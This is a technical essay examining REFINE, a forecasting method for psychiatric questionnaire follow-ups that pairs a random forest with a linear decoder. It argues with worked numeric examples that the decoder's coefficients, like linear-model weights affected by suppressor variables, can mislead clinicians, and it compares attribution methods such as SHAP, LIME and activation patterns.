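Here E(Xₜ | X₀, Z) is the average follow-up for patients with a given set of baseline data. B is a fixed table of numbers, so multiplying everyone's scores by B and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first. B and its inverse then cancel. No forecast from the same baseline data has a lower expected squared error than this average, and Strobl calls REFINE Bayes-optimal in this sense. The result assumes that the forest has learned the average proxy perfectly.

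Strobl correctly concludes that REFINE, unlike AICNN, doesn't require the user to balance prediction error against reconstruction error. But the same algebra holds for any invertible B. If B were filled with random numbers, the forest would learn a meaningless target, the inverse would cancel the effect of B, and in the ideal case the forecasts would be just as good. Optimal forecasts are therefore no evidence that the stabilised items match their labels.

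The cancellation can also happen in an imperfect forest. A forest's output for Dan is a weighted average of the targets of training patients who resemble him. If one forest handles all the items together, its output is a weighted average of these patients' follow-up scores multiplied by B. The decoder removes B exactly, leaving a weighted average of real follow-up scores, as an ordinary forest would produce. B can still affect which patients count as similar, because the trees' splits are fitted to the proxy.

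### Patients who miss the follow-up

Many patients drop out of long studies. For each follow-up time, REFINE uses only the patients who attended. Strobl shows that this is enough if the data are missing at random, which here means that patients who don't return would have had the same distribution of follow-up scores as those with the same baseline data who do. The average score among those who return is then the average for all patients with the same baseline data, so REFINE doesn't need to fill in the missing scores.

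Dropout may depend on how ill people were at the start. *Characterizing sustained social anxiety in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* reports that participants seen at 6, 12 and 18 months had less severe positive symptoms (such as suspiciousness and unusual perceptions) at baseline than those lost to follow-up. REFINE can handle this pattern because baseline symptoms are among its inputs, although the forest will have few severely ill patients to learn from. It can't handle dropout caused by worsening that the baseline data didn't predict. The recorded data can't show which of these happened because the scores needed to distinguish them are missing.

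The protection also covers only the forecasts. Strobl notes that B may reflect which patients returned and that this effect cancels in the final prediction, but it remains in the printed decoder. For example, suppose a one-item questionnaire has a variance of 1 at both visits, and each extra point at baseline raises the expected follow-up score by half a point. The backward regression gives B = 0.5, so the decoder is 2. If dropout halves the variance of the baseline scores among those who return, an extra baseline point still raises the expected follow-up score by half a point, but B falls to about 0.29 and the decoder rises to 3.5. The two models would make the same forecasts, but a clinician comparing their decoders might think the item had become almost twice as important.

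### Many decoders for the same forecasts

Strobl's Theorem 1 describes how much freedom there is in splitting a model into a preprocessor and a decoder. Write *m* for the expected follow-up scores, *g* for any preprocessor and β for any decoder. The theorem assumes that B is invertible and that no item's expected score is an exact linear combination of the others'. Then *g*β equals *m* if and only if Bβ is invertible and

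*g* = *m*(Bβ)⁻¹B.

The right-hand side simplifies to *m*β⁻¹. So anyone can pick whatever invertible decoder they like, and exactly one preprocessor will go with it. Here are four pairs that all forecast 1.0 and −0.5 for Dan:

| Preprocessor's output for Dan | First row of decoder | Second row of decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, −0.05 (REFINE) | 1.79, −0.71 | −0.36, 2.14 |
| −0.05, 0.55 (the same values, swapped) | −0.36, 2.14 | 1.79, −0.71 |
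| 1.0, −0.5 (the forecasts themselves) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0.5, 1.5 (sum and difference of the forecasts) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |

The pairs agree for every other patient too. In the second pair, the mood position holds the sleep value. The third pair is the degenerate model described earlier, whose decoder only copies a finished forecast. REFINE belongs to the same family, and its stabilised items are the forecasts multiplied by B.

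Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, describe the same ambiguity in the values that a trained neural network computes from a medical image or text. They also prove that if a linear formula has some coefficients equal to zero, almost every invertible linear change to its inputs leaves none of them equal to zero. Whether a decoder contains zeros therefore depends on the chosen split as well as on the patients. For example, the third decoder in the table has two zeros, which might suggest that mood and sleep don't affect each other, but REFINE's decoder has none.

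Even smoothing a brain image can be such a change. *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* explains that smoothing with a bell-shaped filter multiplies the image by a matrix. This shrinks fine detail but never to zero, so it can be reversed. The voxels become more correlated, but no information is lost. In principle, a linear model of the smoothed image can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one of the raw image, with different coefficients. Any loss in practice occurs because the shrunken detail is hard to use when data are limited.

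To single out one pair, Strobl imposes an anchoring condition, Bβ = I, where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). Under this condition, applying the decoder β to the true proxy XₜB would give exactly the follow-up scores Xₜ. Only the decoder B⁻¹ satisfies the condition, and only the preprocessor *h* goes with it, which rules out the other three pairs in the table.

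But the anchor is a choice, and it makes the split unique only once B is fixed. Setting B to the identity would satisfy the condition with β also equal to the identity, which is the degenerate model again. The backward regression ties the stabilised items to their labels, because it makes the target in the sleep position the best linear reconstruction of the baseline sleep answers. The strength of this tie depends on the data. In the example, the sleep target is 0.5 times follow-up sleep plus 0.2 times follow-up mood, so it is mostly about sleep. If follow-up sleep predicted baseline sleep poorly, the target could consist mainly of other items and still be labelled "sleep".

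### Inverting B or refitting the decoder

There is a more obvious way to get a decoder. After training the forest, one could regress the follow-up scores on the forest's outputs. With unlimited data this gives the same β, but Strobl's Lemma 3 shows that with *n* patients the errors shrink at different rates:

- inverting B: error of order *n*^(−1/2)
- refitting: error of order *n*^(−1/2) + *a*ₙ

where *a*ₙ is the forest's own error. An error of order *n*^(−1/2) halves when the number of patients quadruples. Flexible methods often learn more slowly. If the forest's error shrank like *n*^(−1/4), halving it would take sixteen times as many patients, and the refitted decoder would inherit this slower rate. Inversion avoids the problem because B comes directly from the recorded scores, without using the forest at all.

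Economists and political scientists know this problem from studies that use a machine-learned measure as an input to a regression. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, give the example of estimating uncertainty about economic policy from the share of newspaper articles that contain certain words. The share is a noisy measure, and the noise pulls the regression coefficient towards zero. In the simplest case, the estimate approaches

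true coefficient × variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

With a true coefficient of 2, a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the estimated coefficient is 1.6. Battaglia and colleagues show that in large samples the usual confidence intervals have about the right width but the wrong centre, so their width doesn't reveal the error. In simulations in *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026), ordinary regression sometimes gave about half the true coefficient and sometimes well over the true value.

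Lemma 3 is mainly a reason to trust the printed table more. It gives less support to the forecasts, because they pass through the forest whichever decoder follows it. Strobl's Theorem 4 puts the error of REFINE's forecasts at order *n*^(−1/2) + *a*ₙ, the same order as the error of the refitted decoder. He takes this to mean that keeping the last step linear doesn't reduce statistical accuracy. The same calculation gives this order for forecasts from a refitted decoder, so the rates alone don't favour inversion for forecasting, although inversion did forecast better in both of Strobl's psychiatric datasets.

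### When B is hard to invert

The rate in Lemma 3 describes what happens as the number of patients grows, and the error in a sample of a few hundred can still be large. The main danger that Strobl names is an ill-conditioned B, one so close to having no inverse that small errors in it become large errors in β. Questionnaires invite this because they often ask about closely related symptoms. Suppose two items, such as low mood and feelings of worthlessness, are so alike that each follow-up item predicts both baseline items almost equally well:

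| B | Estimated off-diagonal entries | First row of decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on the diagonal | 0.40 | 5.6, −4.4 |
| 0.5 on the diagonal | 0.45 | 10.5, −9.5 |

Changing two entries of B by 0.05 can nearly double the decoder's weights, but in the mood and sleep example, adding 0.05 to the off-diagonal entries only moves the first row from 1.79 and −0.71 to 1.90 and −0.95. The effect varies because the error in β equals the error in B multiplied by an inverse on each side, as Strobl's proof shows.

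How much this harms the forecasts depends on whether the items share a forest. If they do, B cancels and the forecast remains an average of real follow-up scores, however extreme the decoder's coefficients are. If each item has its own forest, the errors may not offset each other. With the first B in the table, an error of 0.1 in one stabilised item alone would shift the two forecasts by 0.56 and −0.44.

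REFINE also estimates B separately at each follow-up time. A 19-item scale has 361 coefficients per follow-up, and some follow-ups have far fewer patients than others. Strobl suggests pulling the separate decoders towards a common one. Karlsson and colleagues tried stronger sharing in their own method, using a single matrix for the change between any two consecutive visits. Whether this worked better than separate matrices depended on the dataset and the task. Strobl adds that random forests suit the small and medium-sized tables typical of questionnaire studies, and that larger datasets might need other methods, including deep networks.

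Finally, he suggests replacing the least-squares B with one based on knowledge of the field or with a regularised one, in which a penalty keeps the entries small or stable. Either might make B easier to invert, but it would also change the stabilised items and every number in the printed decoder, while the ideal forecasts stayed the same. Researchers therefore couldn't use forecast accuracy to decide which B is right and would need another test, such as comparing the stabilised sleep values with an independent measure of sleep.

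## What the decoder's coefficients reveal about a forecast

Strobl treats the coefficient matrix as the scientific result and everything before it as preparation. In his account, one table that is the same for every patient replaces SHAP values that vary across patients and items. He calls this global interpretability. The phrase can mean that a single set of weights turns the model's intermediate values into forecasts, which is true of REFINE. It can also mean that a reader can learn from those weights how a patient's answers affect the forecast. A clinician would probably assume the second meaning, and Lipton asks anyone who claims interpretability to define it for this reason.

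Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, point out that ordinary neural networks also end by combining learned features linearly, yet few people call them readable. In their view, weights explain a prediction only if they belong to the model itself, build the prediction directly through a simple operation, and multiply fully interpretable features. REFINE's decoder clearly meets the first two requirements but may not meet the third.

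The arguments below are derivations from Strobl's own definitions, not published findings.

### Any forecast can have this decoder

Strobl's proof that his split is unique contains the identity mentioned earlier, that the stabilised items equal the expected follow-up scores multiplied by B. He states it for a perfectly trained forest, but a version of it holds for any forest, however badly trained. REFINE's forecast is *h*B⁻¹, and multiplying both sides by B gives

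*h* = forecast × B.

The identity can also be used to give any model a preprocessor and a linear decoder. Multiplying the model's forecasts by B produces stabilised items, and multiplying those by B⁻¹ returns the original forecasts. For example, suppose someone rolls dice to forecast Dan's scores and gets 2.0 for mood and 1.0 for sleep. With the B from the two-item example, his stabilised items are 1.3 and 0.9, and the decoder returns 2.0 and 1.0. The decoder has exactly the same coefficient matrix as REFINE, even though the forecasts are random.

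Unlike the dice, REFINE gets the stabilised items by training a forest to predict them from baseline data. This difference is entirely in the preprocessor.

Lobet and Chiaromonte found something similar in trained networks. They built image classifiers that multiply each pixel by a learned coefficient and add up the results, then tested them on artificial images in which they knew where the target shape was. One version classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the target hardly better than chance. According to Lobet and Chiaromonte, the network had formed its prediction early on and carried it through to the coefficients. Its terms had no meaning, even though they added up exactly to its output. Versions with a layer structure suited to images did much better, so a well-chosen constraint can make the terms meaningful. In REFINE, the proxy has to provide that constraint.

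### The decoder comes before the forest

REFINE computes B from the recorded scores, inverts it and only then trains the forest. Written out in terms of covariances, which measure how pairs of scores vary together, the decoder is

β = Cov(Xₜ, X₀)⁻¹ Cov(Xₜ).

The formula contains only linear associations between questionnaire scores, at follow-up and across the two visits, so an analyst could compute the finished matrix without training a forest.

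Two forests can use the baseline answers differently and still share one matrix. Suppose Fay is 50 and her sleep score is one point worse than average. With one forest, her sleep forecast is half her baseline sleep score. The other uses none of her answers and adds 0.05 to the sleep forecast for each year of age above 40. Both models forecast 0.5 for her follow-up sleep and 0, the average, for her mood. In both, her stabilised items are 0.05 for mood and 0.25 for sleep, and the decoder is the same. But if Fay had reported average sleep, the first model would have forecast 0 for sleep and the second would still have forecast 0.5.

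Two well-trained forests would converge on the same forecasts given unlimited data, so such extreme disagreement is unlikely in a large study. But smaller disagreements can easily arise with a few hundred patients and many overlapping questions, and the matrix can't show them.

The matrix also has no row for age or sex, which Strobl calls nuisance covariates and uses in the preprocessing. If the forest gives women a lower stabilised suspiciousness value than men with identical answers, their forecasts will differ too, even though the same coefficients apply to both. Lipton notes that measures such as accuracy and AUC give little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate, which is one reason people ask for interpretable models. But a reader can't tell from REFINE's coefficient matrix whether its forecasts differ by sex.

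In one experiment, Strobl compared two models with the same decoder. He replaced the forest with ordinary linear regression and kept the inverted B. The forecasts became less accurate in all three of his datasets.

In this simplified model, the preprocessor is also a table of weights, C, so a baseline answer affects the forecast through the product Cβ. That product contains the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression of the follow-up items on the baseline data. These are what most clinicians would understand by prognostic coefficients, and they generally differ from β.

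### Weaker links get larger weights

The difference is easiest to see with one item. If the baseline score *x* and the follow-up score both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and are linearly related with correlation *r*, then the slope of the regression line is *r*, as *regression line*, part of Inferential Thinking's introductory statistics textbook, explains. This holds in both directions, so the backward regression gives B = *r*.

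The rest follows from the definitions:

- The decoder is β = 1/*r*.
- The proxy is *r* times the follow-up score. The expected follow-up score is *rx*, so the stabilised item is *r* × *rx* = *r*²*x*.
- The forecast is *r*²*x* × 1/*r* = *rx*.

The forecast is exactly what simple regression would give. For a patient two standard deviations above average at baseline, the numbers are:

| Correlation *r* | Decoder coefficient | Stabilised item | Forecast |
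|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.62 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

One more point at baseline adds 0.9 to the forecast when *r* = 0.9 but only 0.3 when *r* = 0.3, even though the coefficient is three times as large in the second case. The coefficient grows as the prognostic link weakens because it undoes the shrinkage of the stabilised item. Someone ranking symptoms by their coefficients would therefore get the order backwards.

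Correlations of this size are realistic for single symptoms. *Suicidal ideation across depressive episodes*, a nine-year cohort study, compared the severity of each symptom at baseline with its severity when depression returned two, four, six or nine years later. It counted a correlation of 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large, and only insomnia had a large correlation in every later episode. In a set of one-item models, a correlation of 0.5 would give a coefficient of 2 and one of 0.3 would give 3.33, so insomnia, the most persistent symptom, would tend to have one of the smallest coefficients. Strobl's psychiatric follow-ups run from weeks to two years, so his correlations may well be higher, but they should still fall as the interval grows. In the one-item model, the coefficient rises as the correlation falls, and a reader comparing the decoders for month 2 and month 24 might conclude that the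 baseline symptom matters more as time passes.

Small correlations also make the reciprocal unstable. With 300 patients and an estimated *r* of 0.1, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the coefficient could be anything above about 4.7 or a very large negative number. The expected forecast is close to average throughout that range.

The model's developers can partly correct the coefficients by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its stabilised item. In the one-item case, this gives 1/*r* × *r*² = *r*, which is the right size, but with several items it doesn't fix the signs. The developers could easily publish those standard deviations next to the matrix.

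### Negative weights from positive associations

In the earlier two-item example, every entry of B was positive. Worse mood at baseline was associated with both worse mood and worse sleep at follow-up, as was worse sleep at baseline. Yet the decoder's weight was −0.71 from stabilised mood to follow-up sleep and −0.36 from stabilised sleep to follow-up mood.

If all the entries of B are positive and there are at least two items, every forecast must have at least one negative weight. The decoder is the inverse of B, so multiplying the two must give zeros off the diagonal. Each zero is a sum of entries of B multiplied by entries from one column of the decoder. Since the entries of B are all positive, the sum can be zero only if that column contains both positive and negative numbers. B will rarely be all positive in a backward regression on 19 items, but this case shows that a minus sign in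 the decoder needn't reflect any negative association in the data.

To compare these weights with the effect of the answers, some more detail is needed. Assume that all relations are linear, that both items have a standard deviation of 1, and that mood and sleep are uncorrelated within each visit. The last assumption is unrealistic, but it makes the arithmetic short, because the ordinary forward regression is then simply B with its rows and columns exchanged:

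| One more baseline point on | Effect on mood forecast | Effect on sleep forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sleep | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Worse mood at baseline therefore predicts slightly worse sleep later, while the decoder's weight from stabilised mood to sleep is −0.71. Both numbers are correct. In this model, an extra point on the mood question raises stabilised mood by 0.37 and stabilised sleep by 0.17, and the sleep forecast changes by

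−0.71 × 0.37 + 2.14 × 0.17 = 0.10.

The coefficient of −0.71 applies when stabilised mood rises and stabilised sleep stays the same, but a different answer to the mood question would change both values.

The two stabilised items have standard deviations of 0.41 and 0.34 here. Multiplying the weights by these brings the diagonal weights down to about 0.73 and 0.72, which is a reasonable size, but the off-diagonal weights become −0.29 and −0.12, although the real effects are 0.1 and 0.2. These negative weights resemble those of suppressor variables in ordinary regression, where one input helps by cancelling noise in another.

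### What the item labels are worth

REFINE answers part of this objection well. Unlike the dice rolls, which could have been anything, each stabilised item has a definite target, the least-squares reconstruction of its own baseline item. This gives the label "sleep" a basis that an arbitrary internal feature of a neural network lacks. In the linear example, stabilised sleep rises by 0.29 for each point on the sleep question and by 0.17 for each point on the mood question, so it mostly reflects sleep but also depends substantially on mood.

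A stabilised item is also in the questionnaire's units, so a clinic can print it beside the patient's raw score. If a patient's sleep score is 2 points above average but the stabilised value is only 0.4, the model has heavily discounted the answer. A doctor who knows that the patient has slept badly for twenty years can object. A plain forest that outputs only a forecast gives her no comparable number to dispute.

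Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, offer some practical support for showing both values. They worked with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery, and found that a feature such as mean heart rate may be more useful alongside the original heart-rate signal. In their broader experience, models are only as interpretable as their features. In one of their projects, social workers used a linear model with more than 400 features to screen reports of possible child abuse. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One expert understood the feature for two parents with missing dates of birth, but could not see why it should lower a child's risk.

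Zytek and colleagues call a feature trackable if users can link it to the raw data behind it, and simulatable if they could recompute it themselves. Stabilised sleep is trackable in that it comes from a known list of answers plus age and sex, but hardly anyone could recompute it from hundreds of trees. A doctor can see from the label which question the value is meant to represent, but not why this patient's value is 0.4.

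A stabilised item has the same units as the raw item, but its value can be closer to zero than the best estimate of the patient's true score. Suppose, in the one-item case, that the symptom never changes and the two answers differ only through independent noise. The correlation *r* is then the share of the variance that comes from real differences between patients, and the best linear estimate of the patient's true score is *rx*. The stabilised item is *r*²*x*. It shrinks twice because the noisy follow-up predicts the baseline imperfectly and the noisy baseline predicts the proxy imperfectly. With *r* = 0.3 and a raw score of 2, the best estimate of the true score is 0.6, but the stabilised value is 0.18.

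A doctor who took 0.18 as the model's estimate of how ill the patient is now would be badly misled. The model shrinks the distance between every patient's answer and the average to 9% of its original size, so the low value doesn't reflect anything specific to her patient. She would need to know the usual amount of shrinkage to notice when a patient's was different. A developer could show her this by plotting stabilised against raw scores for all patients, which would also show how much the stabilised value varies among people who gave the same answer.

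### Tracing a forecast back to the answers

A reader can use the decoder alone for some questions about a forecast, while others need the preprocessor:

| Question | What is needed |
|---|---|
| How do Dan's stabilised values combine into his forecast? | Decoder |
| How would the forecast change if one stabilised value rose and the rest stayed fixed? | Decoder |
| Which follow-up items help to reconstruct baseline sleep? | B, the inverse of the decoder |
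| How would the forecast change if Dan had answered the sleep question differently? | Preprocessor and decoder |
| How much do age and sex matter? | Preprocessor and decoder |
| Does bad sleep matter more for people with low mood? | Preprocessor and decoder |

Methods for analysing the two steps together already exist. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend SHAP to chains in which one model's output is the next model's input. In their finance example, a bank decides on loans using a customer's bank statements and credit score. The score is often the output of another company's model, and Chen and colleagues warn that opaque scores can hide discrimination. Even if the bank published its weight for the credit score, the customer would not know what had gone into the score. Similarly, a patient could know the decoder's coefficient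 for a stabilised item without knowing what had gone into the item.

Their method starts at the end of the chain and works backwards. For REFINE, this means splitting each stabilised item into contributions from the baseline data, multiplying these by the decoder's weights and adding up the results. The multiplication is exact because the decoder is linear. Suppose that SHAP splits Dan's stabilised values, 0.55 and −0.05, as in the first two columns:

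| Input | Stabilised mood | Stabilised sleep | Mood forecast | Sleep forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood answer | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sleep answer | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Dan's age contributes 1.79 × 0.36 − 0.36 × 0.12, or about 0.6, to his mood forecast, which is more than half of the total. If his doctor had only the decoder and the two stabilised values, she would calculate contributions of 0.98 from stabilised mood and 0.02 from stabilised sleep, and would naturally conclude that his mood answer accounted for nearly all of the forecast.

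The last two columns don't depend on the choice of B, because the decoder cancels it here too. Applying SHAP directly to the complete model gives the same result. So finding out how a patient's answers led to the forecast takes the same work as it does for an ordinary forest, even with the coefficient matrix.

This brings back the patient-by-patient explanations that Strobl wanted to avoid, and it also requires choosing a reference group, because SHAP compares each patient with one. Chen and colleagues show how much that choice matters, using a network's prediction of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex were prominent when he was compared with the general population. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Anyone analysing REFINE's forest this way would have to decide whether to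 compare Dan with all patients in the study or only with those his own age, and the second choice could remove most of the 0.6 for age.

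## Why the weights of a linear model can mislead

REFINE's coefficients are hard to read partly because each one multiplies a stabilised item. The coefficients, or weights, of an ordinary linear model are also easy to misread, even though it has no preprocessor.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why the weights of linear models that decode brain activity can mislead. Such a model might tell whether a person is imagining moving the left or the right hand. Researchers often took a large weight on a sensor as evidence that the brain area it measured was involved. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who chose where to cut on this basis could remove the wrong tissue and leave behind the tissue that should have been removed.

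### An input that only cancels noise

Suppose one sensor picks up the signal of interest, *s*, together with interference from the heartbeat, *d*. A second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = *s* + *d*
x₂ = *d*

Subtracting the second input from the first leaves exactly *s*, so the best linear model has weights of 1 and −1. Both inputs have weights of the same size, although the second contains no signal.

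The second sensor is still useful. If the signal has a variance of 1 and the heartbeat a variance of 4, the first sensor's correlation with the signal is only 0.45 and the second's is 0, but together they recover the signal perfectly. An input like x₂, which improves a prediction without being associated with the outcome itself, is called a suppressor variable.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two groups differ on the first input but have the same average on the second, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative second input twice the weight of the first. That weight is positive, so a reader can't identify suppressors by looking for negative weights.

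Haufe and colleagues call such weights an extraction filter because they describe how to extract the signal from the data. A filter has to both amplify the signal and cancel the noise, and an input's weight alone can't show how much of it serves each purpose.

### From weights to patterns

To find out where the signal is, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights into an activation pattern. For a model with one output, the formula is

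*a* = Σ*w* / (variance of the output)

where *w* is the list of weights and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the inputs. In the heartbeat example, Σ is

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 4 |
| x₂ | 4 | 4 |

The entry for x₁ is 5×1 + 4×(−1) = 1, and the entry for x₂ is 4×1 + 4×(−1) = 0. The output is *s*, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). The same formula turns the weights of 1 and 2 in the other example into a pattern proportional to (1, 0). Each entry is the slope from regressing that input on the model's output, so it shows how strongly the input reflects the signal the model extracts.

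Haufe and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors, where they knew which sensors contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true map, and penalised versions reached at most 0.76, while the patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. The models also gave consistently large weights across datasets to a corner that contained only interference, so those misleading weights would have passed a significance test. A penalty that sets most weights to zero does not reliably remove suppressors either, because removing them may make the predictions worse.

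If the inputs are uncorrelated, each entry of Σ*w* is an input's weight times its variance, so the weights can be read directly once the inputs are on the same scale. For a square decoder like REFINE's, the pattern is the inverse transpose of the weight matrix, which recovers B.

For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the outcome, which an analyst can calculate without fitting a model. The pattern therefore describes the data well but is little help in understanding how this model combines its inputs.

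### A marker that differs between the sexes

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a clinical version. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. With invented numbers, the marker levels might be:

| | Healthy | Ill |
|---|---|---|
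| Men | 10 | 14 |
| Women | 14 | 18 |

A level of 14 means illness in a man and health in a woman. The following model separates the groups perfectly, giving 0 to everyone healthy and 4 to everyone ill:

score = marker − 4 × (1 if female, 0 if male) − 10

If a quarter of each sex is ill, the average score is 1 for both, so the covariance between sex and score is 0. The activation pattern is 1 for the marker and 0 for sex. A clinician who saw the weight of −4 might still conclude that women are less likely to have the disease.

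An auditor checking for discrimination could make a worse mistake by reading the weight on sex as unequal treatment and removing sex from the model. Only the marker would remain, and a cut-off of 14 would then flag every healthy woman as ill. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make the general point that a model may use a protected attribute to make its output independent of that attribute. They also suggest age as a likely suppressor in medicine, when a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age.

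### Which attribution methods credit a suppressor

Switching from weights to a more elaborate explanation often doesn't help. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) studied a problem with correlated noise and two inputs, the second of which had no association with the outcome by construction. They derived the best possible classifier and worked out what each explanation method would output for it.

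| Method | What it measures | Credits the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change in output per unit of input | Yes |
| SHAP | Shapley contributions for one case | Yes |
| LIME | Weights of a linear model fitted around one case | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Accuracy lost when an input is shuffled | Yes |
| Partial dependence | Average output if every case had a given value | Yes |
| Counterfactuals | Smallest change that reverses a decision | Yes |
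| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity added up along a path to the case | Yes |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of input and output | No |
| M-plot | Average output among cases that do have a given value | No |
| FIRM | How much those averages vary | No |

Partial dependence and the M-plot give different results for sex because the blood marker differs between women and men. Partial dependence sets everyone's sex to female and gets an average score of −1, then sets it to male and gets 3. These averages include combinations that don't exist in the data, such as a woman with a marker level of 10. The M-plot averages the scores of real women and real men separately, and both averages are 1.

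SHAP often treats the inputs as independent. For a healthy woman with a level of 14, it then assigns a contribution of +1 to the marker and −2 to her sex, as if her blood test were evidence of illness and her sex were evidence against it. A version of SHAP that accounts for the correlation assigns −0.5 to each. This is less misleading, but it still attributes half of the total contribution to sex, so accounting for correlations isn't always enough.

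The practical effect can be large. In the 64-pixel benchmark from *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each method separated pixels that carried signal from pixels that didn't. Even when the classifier was almost perfect, LIME and permutation importance stayed at about 0.6, while the activation pattern and FIRM came close to 1. They caution that these figures may not hold elsewhere, because nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in a given field.

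A true risk factor can also get the wrong sign. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulated patients among whom type 2 diabetes was more common at a high body mass index (BMI), then predicted diabetes from BMI and two measures of blood sugar. The Shapley values for high BMI were negative. In the simulation, BMI raises blood sugar even without diabetes, so among patients with equally high blood sugar, a high BMI explains part of the elevation and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Martin and Haufe's corrected Shapley values restore the expected sign, but computing them requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and researchers rarely have one for a psychiatric questionnaire.

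### Suppressors in nonlinear models

A nonlinear model has no single list of weights to convert. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, begin with an example in which the outcome depends on whether two signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign:

x₁ = s₁ + *d*
x₂ = s₂ − *d*
x₃ = *d*

The best classifier uses x₃ to remove noise from the other two inputs and then multiplies them, giving (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂. Near a given case, a linear approximation to this product has weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, these are 1, 2 and 1, so the suppressor x₃, which is pure noise, looks as important as x₁. Its apparent importance also changes from case to case, which a reader could easily mistake for a real difference between patients.

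PatternLocal fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does. It then weights real training cases by their similarity to that case and regresses each input on the linear model's output. In the example, this turns the model's weights of 1, 2 and 1 into values proportional to 1, 2 and 0. But that calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs are almost uncorrelated, so the correction changes little.

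Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images of simple block shapes on a noisy background. In some versions they smoothed the noise, which turned background pixels into suppressors, meaning that a network could use them to remove noise from the shape's pixels. The networks classified at least 90% of the images correctly, and the researchers measured how far each explanation's highlighted pixels lay from the true shape. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on the nonlinear tasks, except when the shapes moved and rotated against smoothed noise. There, simple edge detectors, which don't use the model at all, did as well or better. In a separate test, PatternLocal's advantage over LIME grew with the share of smoothed noise, which is good evidence that it was removing suppressors.

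The results on brain scans with artificial lesions were weaker than the paper's claim of consistent improvement. Over whole images, PatternLocal's distance from the true lesions was 0.166, compared with 0.101 for integrated gradients (lower is better). When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, 0.102, but 83% of its remaining importance fell outside the lesions. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images where they knew where the lesions were, information a hospital does not have for tuning.

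### True of the model, false of the disease

The weight is still correct. Changing the sex field in a patient's record from male to female lowers the marker model's score by 4, and deleting the field would make the model worse. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several senses in which an input can be unimportant: the model's output may not depend on it, it may add no information about the outcome once the other inputs are known, or predictions may be just as good without it. Sex matters to the marker model in all of these senses. The error is to treat the −4 as evidence about who gets the disease.

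The alternative standard has problems too. Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is associated with the outcome by itself. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, none of the three inputs meets this requirement, because x₁ and x₂ are informative only in combination. Martin and Haufe accept that, for this reason, looking at inputs one at a time is not enough.

A clinician needs the weights for some tasks and the associations for others, though neither shows what to treat. If she suspects a typing error in the record, she needs the weight of that input to work out how far the error moved the score. More often, she reads a table of coefficients to learn which symptoms are signs of a poor outcome, and compares it with what she knows about the illness. For that she needs the associations. Wilming and colleagues point out that, with only the weights, she might reject a good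 model because it uses an input she knows to be unrelated to the disease.

### Overlapping questions

Questionnaire items are rarely pure suppressors, because most symptoms have at least some association with later symptoms. They do overlap heavily, though, and this is enough to separate weights from associations. Suppose low mood and feelings of worthlessness correlate at 0.8 at baseline, all scores have a standard deviation of 1, and mood correlates with the outcome at 0.5. The regression weights then depend on worthlessness as follows:

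| Correlation of worthlessness with outcome | Weight of mood | Weight of worthlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | −0.28 |

In the last row, patients who feel more worthless do worse on average, yet the weight is negative. The negative weight means that among patients with equally low mood, those who feel more worthless do slightly better. Few readers would infer this from a minus sign in a table. The correlation between the items also makes the weights less certain. Their standard errors are about 1.7 times as large as they would be for uncorrelated items with the same residual noise.

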